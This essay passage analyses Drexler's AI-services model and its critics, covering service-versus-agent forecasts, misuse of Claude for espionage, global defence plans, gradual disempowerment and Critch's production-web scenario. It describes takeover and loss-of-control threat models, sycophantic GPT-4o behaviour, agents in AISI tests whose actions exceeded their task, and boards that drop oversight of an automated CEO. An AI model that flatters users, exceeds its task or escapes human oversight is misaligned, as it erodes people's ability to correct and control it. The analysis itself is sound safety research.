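The cancer project illustrates both problems. A service that ran whole clinical trials would have to understand medicine, law, budgets and patients, and pursue a plan for years. Fifty smaller services would each have a more limited task, but they would have to share everything that mattered about the trial, including things nobody had expected to matter.

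Ngo doubts that people can divide complex work well enough, and he also thinks separate services may be inefficient. People reuse most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, it would probably take less work to combine them in one system than to develop them many times. That system would be more efficient still if it could pick up a new task as quickly as a person does, without retraining. Ngo thinks developers who built such a system would have built the kind of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about.

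He also points out that the only known general intelligence belongs to a species of individuals who pursue open-ended goals. Drexler replies to such comparisons that organisms have to survive and reproduce, whereas developers build AI systems to do a job. An animal needs to persist and to be able to change itself, but developers can build an AI system without either ability.

Based on the history of machine learning, Shah thought a single AGI agent would outperform services at most tasks once someone could build it. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained "end to end", from raw input to final output, had beaten systems with stages that engineers designed by hand, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics. He still expected services to arrive first, because structured systems tend to be available sooner and need less computing. Drexler thinks end-to-end training is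 compatible with his model, because developers can use it within each service and then combine the services. That is true, but if training works better when it covers more of a job, developers will keep making the services larger.

Drexler wants services to be in place before the first AGI agent, so it matters which arrives first. He expected agents to need conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services could grow out of ordinary research. In the discussion of Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked why somebody wouldn't assemble an agent from services as soon as that was possible. Shah answered that existing techniques produced systems that optimised over limited periods, and that nobody quite knew how to use them to build a long-term planner. Dai replied that long-term planning would be one of the services, and that someone in a hurry could remove the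 part that makes its plans readable to people and send the plans straight to machines. Shah accepted that this disagreement was important and that Drexler's arguments shouldn't convince everyone.

Dai's scenario now looks closer to what happened. Turning general language models into agents required a much smaller breakthrough than Drexler expected. He conceded in 2023 that general agents might be more directly accessible than people had thought.

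### How far does capability divide?

The economist Robin Hanson took Drexler's side in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). He calls a service "lumpy" if it covers a wide set of tasks that several separate services would do much less efficiently. He thinks Drexler and his critics agree that people can see and control the connections between services more easily than the inner workings of each service. They disagree about how large each service will have to be for efficiency.

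Hanson compares this with an old disagreement about firms. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up under one monopolist, and the monopolists to merge until a few ran everything. Economists have since found that a firm tends to do better making something itself than buying it if the work needs close coordination with the firm's central decisions, or if it is hard to write a useful contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, and most scholars no longer think that unregulated firms would become huge.

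He accuses the critics of treating this history as irrelevant to AI. He says they also ignore the history of software, in which beginners typically overestimate how easily they can build a large program with little internal structure. Even the machine-learning systems of 2019 had plenty of structure, and he expected systems of much wider scope to need more.

Hanson's test gives different results for different work. A hospital can easily specify a service that takes a name and an appointment time and sends a reminder. It would struggle to write a contract for "run the hospital well", because so much depends on circumstances the contract can't list. By this reasoning, reminders will split off into a separate service, while the broad planning work stays together.

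Hanson also quotes Peter McCluskey, a blogger whom Drexler had only mildly persuaded. McCluskey expected that dividing the search for cancer cures into tasks that people could check would delay the cures, perhaps by hours or perhaps months. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use an AGI agent, but the cancer example was close enough to unsettle him.

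If large AI firms are the danger, Hanson would start with the policies that encourage large technology firms. His examples include the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. But his comparison covers the cost of coordinating work, and the concentration that soon appeared in AI came mostly from the cost of learning.

### One model for many tasks

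Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report came out, argues that the report neglected foundation models. In 2018 it was natural to imagine a new model for each task. Barnett doesn't blame Drexler for the omission, since the report appeared about two months before OpenAI's GPT-2.

To illustrate the economics, Barnett imagines that it costs $1 trillion to train a model from scratch for any one task, such as translating, driving or stacking boxes. A company could instead spend $999 billion on a general model and then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

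| Tasks automated | A new model for each | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 3 | $3 trillion | $1.002 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

With separate models, companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others over decades. With a general model, they would quickly go from automating almost nothing to almost anything. Barnett calls this rapid shift one big lump of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson predicted.

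The advantage depends on the number of tasks and on what separate models cost. If a general model costs *F*, a separate model *S* and an adaptation *a*, the general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds

*F*/(*S* − *a*).

When training was cheap, training a separate model for each task could easily cost less than adapting a general one. Suppose a general model cost $1 million to train and $1,000 to adapt to each task, while a separate model cost $10,000. A company would need 112 tasks before the general model saved money, and few companies had that many. Barnett argues that good performance on hard tasks now takes so much computing that repeating the training for each one would be extremely wasteful.

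This supports Ngo's argument about shared faculties. It also changes who supplies AI, since only a few firms can afford to train the best general models. A flaw in one of those models can spread to everything built on it.

Barnett still expects some specialisation, because a general model costs more to run. Suppose a general model translates a page for 1 cent, a compressed version does it for 0.2 cents, and the compressed version costs $400,000 to make. It pays for itself after 50 million pages. A translation company may translate that many, but an AI chief executive will never make 50 million strategic decisions. Barnett thinks a chief executive would benefit from being extremely general, whatever it cost to run. Running costs therefore favour specialists for frequent, routine work, but give little reason to specialise the systems that plan on a large scale, which are the greater worry.

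A reader of Barnett's post argued that Barnett had still given Drexler too much credit. Drexler had pictured separate products that people could combine, but the reader said that a handful of companies were each selling one large model. Each model's copies shared the same memories and largely the same values, and an upgrade changed them all at once. If the copies ever pursued a goal, the reader argued, they would behave much more like one agent than like a market. Barnett accepted that identical copies counted against Drexler's view, but replied that GPT-4 was a bounded service whose copies didn't coordinate on any long-term plan. He added that human assistants are also general, and human labour is still divided into separate jobs.

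Drexler reviewed his report in 2023 and judged it favourably on the whole. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, though language models were unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but found that one general technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He thought this helped specialisation, because developers could adapt a general model to a particular role with further training or just a prompt.

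He was less confident about the comparison with agents. His argument that an AGI agent would be more complex than a set of services had lost much of its force because a single model now combined so many abilities, though he didn't think this was decisive. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were worth more than services, but he thought people would probably build them anyway, and he attributed part of their appeal to inertia and bragging rights. He also expected the services that deal directly with people to become functionally equivalent to aligned general agents while remaining easier to monitor and correct. If so, customers may see no difference between the two, and the case for services will depend on how they work internally.

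### Which parts of the forecast have held up?

Drexler's report contains several forecasts that people tend to accept or reject together, although the evidence for them differs.

Drexler was largely right that research would be automated a step at a time. Reward models took over much of the judging of answers, which people had done one comparison at a time. In some of the experiments on emergent misalignment, language models wrote the training questions and graded the results, while people decided what to test. Programming was automated in a similar way at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where AI-written changes still went through the engineers' existing procedure. Drexler had predicted that people would move from technical work towards describing tasks and evaluating results. The fall in human review at that company suggests that people may give up some of the evaluation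 too.

Outsiders have a harder time establishing how much of the leading laboratories' research AI now does, because they depend heavily on what the companies choose to measure and publish. Automating research in steps also doesn't require a different system for each step, since one general model can propose an experiment, write the code and grade the outcome.

That is why the forecast of specialisation has done worse. Most of the abilities are in a few general models, which developers then divide into services through prompts, further training and limits on access. A service built this way starts with abilities unrelated to its task, and customers may not want to pay to have them removed or blocked.

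Drexler's forecast that development would stay separate from use has held up better. This separation helped when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, because OpenAI could return to an earlier version that it already understood.

But a fixed model's behaviour can still change while it is in use. In his summary of the report, Shah objected that Drexler had not dealt with systems that learn or plan during use, for example by writing to an external memory. Language-model agents do this routinely, so an agent can follow a plan that didn't exist when its developers tested the network. Testing before release therefore gives less assurance than Drexler hoped.

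Today's agents can be classed as bounded products or as early AGI agents, depending on which part of Drexler's definition one considers. The agents in AISI's tests had the breadth of an AGI agent, but their task was bounded and their developers had trained them beforehand. In those two respects they resemble the stable, task-focused agents that Drexler expected services to supply, although some of their actions went far beyond the task.

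Branwen was right that people would want systems that act, and Ngo was right that putting many abilities in one system would be efficient. Neither result required an open-ended goal. However, a customer can use the same general model to fix one fault in a program or to keep a business growing indefinitely, and the developer may only have to change the instructions and let the agent keep its notes. Drexler had assumed that an AGI agent would be hard to build and would bring little benefit. Once a company sells a general agent for bounded work, removing the bound takes very little effort, so even a small commercial advantage may tempt someone to do it.

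## What dangers remain if no service is an agent?

A bounded service works for whoever sets its task, so it can do serious harm without any aims of its own. Drexler acknowledges this in a chapter of his report titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks". Many of the risks it describes come from services that do what their clients ask.

People can already use AI services to do harm, and Drexler expects more advanced services to help them in ways nobody has yet imagined, though he expects services to help defenders too. Even without malice, one person's service may threaten another person's job, business, privacy or military security. For example, a clinic that automates its bookings saves money but puts its receptionists out of work. Better software can't settle this conflict, because the manager and the receptionists both have legitimate interests.

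Drexler also worries about services that please the people they harm. He noted that AI was already making games more addictive and optimising messages for appeal regardless of truth. Keeping a player in a game for ten more minutes is as bounded a task as translating a page. An approval model won't reliably flag this as harmful, because the player likes the game. A model trained on his family's judgements might flag it, but using that model would mean overruling an adult's choice about how to spend his evening. Drexler thinks these questions of values and policy may be intractable.

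### Misuse so far

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring had deliberately misused its Claude model for espionage against companies and government agencies. The group reportedly broke into a few of them before Anthropic closed the group's accounts. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and its account doesn't establish how far the group would have got without AI. But it does show that attackers found a commercial model useful enough to use in a real campaign.

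In laboratory work, by contrast, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 found that AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant overall improvement. This is somewhat reassuring about those models and those users, but it doesn't show that the models had no effect. If 10 out of 100 unaided novices and 15 out of 100 aided ones completed a task, the aided group's success rate would be 50% higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial also can't show whether later models would help novices, or whether any model would help experts.

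The two results don't conflict. An intruder can try an attack on software many times with little effort and see at once whether it worked, while a novice in a laboratory also needs hands-on skill, equipment and materials. How much AI services help bad actors therefore depends on the skill the user already has and on how much of the job a computer can do.

### Where does a service become an agent?

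Drexler also lists the danger that people will use services to build an AGI agent. A ban would have to specify what it forbids, and he admits that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents.

A bounded service can become an agent gradually. Suppose a clinic's booking software at first books one appointment and stops. Its developers then let it keep notes so that it can learn which patients tend to cancel. Later they let it plan a year ahead, spend a budget and decide which problems to work on. Finally, the clinic's manager tells it to keep the clinic growing. The software now has an open-ended goal and considerable means of pursuing it, but it is hard to say which change made it an agent.

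Peter McCluskey, the blogger whom Hanson quoted, thought the extreme cases were clear. Software that waits for a command, returns a result and goes back to its earlier state has a narrow goal, while a system that exists to raise a company's share price does not. Memory makes the cases in between harder to classify. He still expected machine-learning engineers to agree on the cases that matter, even if they couldn't explain the distinction to others.

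Wei Dai was less hopeful. He found the idea of a service much vaguer than that of an AGI agent, because it covers everything from image classifiers to systems that plan strategy or do AI research, and no clear line separates the more advanced services from agents.

Dai suggested that someone could build an agent around a planning service. Shah answered that Drexler wouldn't call the result an AGI agent, because nobody would have trained the whole system towards one long-term goal and its behaviour would depend on what someone asked the planner to do. People could also inspect its plans and change its goal, as in Drexler's open agency.

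Shah's distinction matters mainly for people who want to use the system safely, since they can add these checks. Someone who wants a plan for seizing power wouldn't want the checks. A legal limit on task length would be similarly weak, because a developer could link many short tasks through shared notes. A regulator would do better to set graded limits on several things, such as how much money a system can spend, what it can access and how long its records last, though determined developers could still evade these limits.

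### Can people build defences first?

Deliberately building an agent is a strategic problem because the outcome depends on the choices of many separate people. A safe design protects against its own failures but not against a rival who builds an agent instead. In Ngo's example, agents are the bigger threat overall if they are ten times as dangerous as services and people have more than a 10% chance of eventually building them.

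Drexler accepts that somebody will probably build an AGI agent unless others actively prevent it. He argues that the world can prepare:

1. Services can reach a superintelligent level before anyone builds an AGI agent.
2. People can then use them to design and install defences while no hostile agent is there to interfere.
3. Strong enough defences can stop later agents from gaining power, whatever those agents want.

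The preparation would begin with a contest between AI services, some inventing attacks and others inventing defences. The contest would run in simulations that favoured the attackers, and the real defenders would then get far more resources than they appeared to need in the simulations. Once the defences were in place, surveillance would have to collect enough information to establish the most that anyone who might be a threat could physically do. Crude defences might require harsh restrictions on what people could own, but Drexler hopes that well-designed defences could work with milder restrictions.

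Part of his confidence comes from how Bostrom defines a "superpower". An agent has one, for example in hacking or strategy, only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. An agent with superintelligent hacking skills might have one if it appeared in today's world, but not in a world where superintelligent services had already secured the computers.

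The plan needs time, but it has advantages over building a friendly agent to run the world. It doesn't require anyone to write down human values in a form that everyone accepts, take control of the world without provoking an attack from powerful opponents, or solve the problem of aligning an AGI agent.

Dai asked where that time would come from. Drexler argues that powerful services can come before agents, but the plan works only if they come long enough before. If someone can build an agent from services as soon as the services exist, there is no time to prepare unopposed. And if an agent could take over an unprepared world, some people would have a strong reason to build one before the defences were ready.

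Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that building an agent quickly brings such an advantage, because an agent wouldn't be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai replied that the world would then need no special defence, because ordinary police and armies could use services against an agent just as they would against human criminals. Since Drexler describes a special defence at length, Dai argued, he must expect a delay. The best reason Dai could find for expecting one was the claim that agents need conceptual breakthroughs. Language-model agents have since weakened that claim.

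A simple calculation shows how much depends on the delay. Suppose *n* organisations are able to build a dangerous agent, each has a probability *q* of doing so in any year, independently of the others, and the defences take *T* years. The probability that nobody builds one in time is

(1 − *q*)ⁿᵀ.

| Organisations able to build an agent | Years until defences are ready | Chance that nobody builds one first (*q* = 2%) |
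|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 20 | 3 | 30% |
| 100 | 3 | 0.2% |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate a tension in Drexler's case. He expects AI capability to be spread so widely that no single system could overpower the rest. Spreading it also increases the number of people who could build an agent.

Concentrating AI capability has its own dangers. Drexler acknowledges that rapid progress with private tools could open a wide gap between the leading developer and everyone else. One reader of his work imagined a country that secretly develops much better computing hardware and could then try to dominate the others using only AI services. It would have what Bostrom calls superpowers, and other countries' defences might fail.

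Ngo doubted the plan because it needs very good global coordination. If services turn out not to be very dangerous, Ngo thought, people will probably conclude that the warnings about AI were wrong and have little interest in a worldwide system of defence. Shah thought that, given a long enough delay, people could use services to build systems that controlled new agents the way governments control most people today.

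A surveillance system thorough enough to find every hidden agent would also give whoever ran it great power over everyone else. Rival states would have trouble believing that the system was purely defensive, since, as Drexler notes, weapons for defence can often be used to attack. He imagines impartial security services, but acknowledges that they raise questions about law and constitutional order, which he leaves open.

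### Which services arrive first?

Dai had a separate objection that would apply even if nobody ever built an agent. He thought many of the services that increase risk need only narrow technical skill, while many of those that reduce it need general reasoning. For example, designing a dangerous new technology is a technical problem, but advising people whether to develop it requires an understanding of politics, economics, human weaknesses and the ways the future may differ from the past. If the technical services arrive first, people will have to cope with what those services produce before such advice is available.

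Dai concluded that a world of services might be quite unsafe and hard to make safe. He thought agents would be highly unsafe by default but that research might make them safe, so he opposed pushing for services until people better understood the order in which services and agents would arrive. Ngo thought this was a good point and withdrew part of his own conclusion.

Shah suggested that developers could add services that help people make judgements. One might estimate how disruptive a technology would be, another might check whether a plan closed off too many future options, and a third might look for blind spots in the plan's human authors. Dai asked how anyone would build them. History contains few examples of each kind of disruption, and a model trained on old cases may miss what is new about the next one. A general reasoner might do better, but by the time one existed, AI would already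 have created many of the technologies people needed advice about. People would also have to know whether to trust its answers. Shah said he couldn't really explain how to build such services, and that he was optimistic because AI had generally taken on more and more complex tasks.

General models complicate Dai's argument, because the same model that writes software can also discuss the effects of a new technology. The two abilities may arrive together but still not become reliable at the same time. Developers can train a model to find security holes by checking whether each attack works, whereas it may take 20 years to learn whether advice about a new technology was good. Feedback therefore improves technical skill more than it improves such advice, even within a single model.

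Researchers could test this by training a model only on text written before a certain year, describing to it a technology that came into use later, and comparing its forecast of the technology's social effects with what happened. They could also run trials like Hong and colleagues' in which some officials or managers make decisions with AI advice and others without it, and experts judge the results years later. Repeating both tests on successive models, alongside tests of harmful technical skills, would show whether good judgement or harmful skill was improving faster. Dai's case would be weaker if judgement kept pace, but if the gap widened with each new model, his case would be stronger and developers would have a reason to hold back some technical services until advice had caught up. Dai expected holding services back to be hard, because simple services that many people can use may be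 enough to do the damage.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Each danger so far has involved somebody who wants a harmful result, or at least a product with harmful effects. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future even if nobody wanted that and no AI system tried to seize power. As Kulveit summarizes the argument in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, economies, states and cultures serve people mostly because they have needed people. Once they no longer need human thought, they will have less reason to serve human interests.

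A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content, and workers who are unhappy with it can strike. If AI services do nearly all the work, the government can collect its revenue from a few companies, and strikes no longer put pressure on it. This could happen even if every service has a bounded task and does what its client asks. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

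In an interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, used history to illustrate that owning nearly everything at the start of a great change doesn't guarantee influence at the end. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, but it mostly missed out on the new wealth that followed. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads.

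But other people gained what the aristocrats and kings lost. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar point about the whole argument. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. AI might supply most films, books and news, but people with money would still decide what to buy. The leaders of the main states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. Davidson concludes that, unless AI is misaligned, power will probably concentrate in the hands of a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

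Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of income a year. They share 60 units equally as wages, and the ten people who own all the capital split the other 40. AI then triples output and ends wages, so the ten owners receive 30 units each and the other 90 people receive nothing. A 20% tax on capital income, shared equally among everyone, would give each person 0.6 units, the same as their old wage. Human beings still receive all the income, as Davidson says, and the tax is easily affordable. But 90 of them now depend on a payment that the other ten might stop, and they can no longer threaten to withhold their work.

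Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake to refuse to hand decisions to AI that is well aligned and more competent than people. One reply was that he should specify whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it served the state in general, officials might end up approving its decisions without real power over them. If it served the president, a republic could turn into a personal dictatorship. The AI could be perfectly obedient in both cases, so its obedience doesn't determine who governs.

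Davidson thinks one version of universal disempowerment is worth considering. In it, AI systems don't seek power but are somewhat misaligned, and companies sell flattering, mildly addictive ones because customers prefer them. People who want honest advice become a shrinking minority, and the rest stop asking where their share of the world's resources is going. This is Drexler's worry about seductive services on a much larger scale. Davidson doubts that this partial alignment would last, because people would have millions of AI systems working on the problem, but he doesn't rule it out.

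### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how competition could produce a similar loss of control. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that use it heavily outcompete those that don't, and the software eventually replaces most managers and then most other staff. The automated companies trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that customers have suffered, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies keep expanding and eventually use up the farmland, water and air that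 people need to live.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, then with banks automating themselves instead of being left behind, and it ends the same way each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out which steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one member wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one person. Similarly, shutting down one automated company would leave the pressure on all the others.

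Paul Christiano, who proposed approval-directed agents, objected that the systems in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense. An automated chief executive that really served the shareholders could compete just as hard and spend the proceeds on what the shareholders wanted. If food became scarce, it would put as much effort into securing food as it had into building factories. It would also tell the board where things were heading. He thought preserving human values would make a company only slightly less efficient.

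Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. A system that makes the right decision 99.99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 10,000 decisions in a row right. He suggested that the automated chief executive would at first meet the board regularly to correct its course. Because the meetings would slow the company down, the board would tell the chief executive to carry on without them, even after it warned that its decisions would then suit the board less well. Each board might still wish that all the other companies' boards would keep their meetings.

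Suppose each of two companies is worth 10 to its owners if both keep the meetings and 6 if both drop them. If only one drops them, it is worth 12 and its rival 4. Each board can add 2 to its company's value by dropping the meetings, whatever the rival does. Both boards therefore drop them, and each company ends up worth 6 instead of 10, even though no AI system has disobeyed anyone.

Companies can escape this trap if they face the same choice repeatedly, because each can respond to a rival's defection by dropping its own meetings. Repetition can sustain collusion between services in the same way. Davidson expects this kind of cooperation among the few states and companies that will matter most, with AI helping them reach and check agreements. Critch is less confident. He notes that antitrust law can hinder agreements between companies, and he would rather see more researchers work on bargaining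 and cooperation than on making individual systems more obedient. In his story, even if a regulator demands detailed reports, companies move to countries with looser rules, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind.

The production web shows that an open-ended process can continue even when every service in it is bounded. A company can buy a separate service for each decision, and each service can stop once it has answered, while the company keeps growing for as long as competition rewards growth. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of the code as output grew, although no AI system had pushed them out. This is far less serious than losing control of an economy, but the engineers faced the same sort of pressure.

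Davidson suggests that people can deal with gradual disempowerment as it appears, because slow change gives them time to understand it and capable AI to help them respond. That is sensible advice for problems that are easier to solve later, but it suits this one less well because workers and voters have the most influence while economies and governments still need them. Most people will find it easier to win rules on who owns AI companies, who receives the companies' income and who can overrule their AI systems before workers' labor loses its value.
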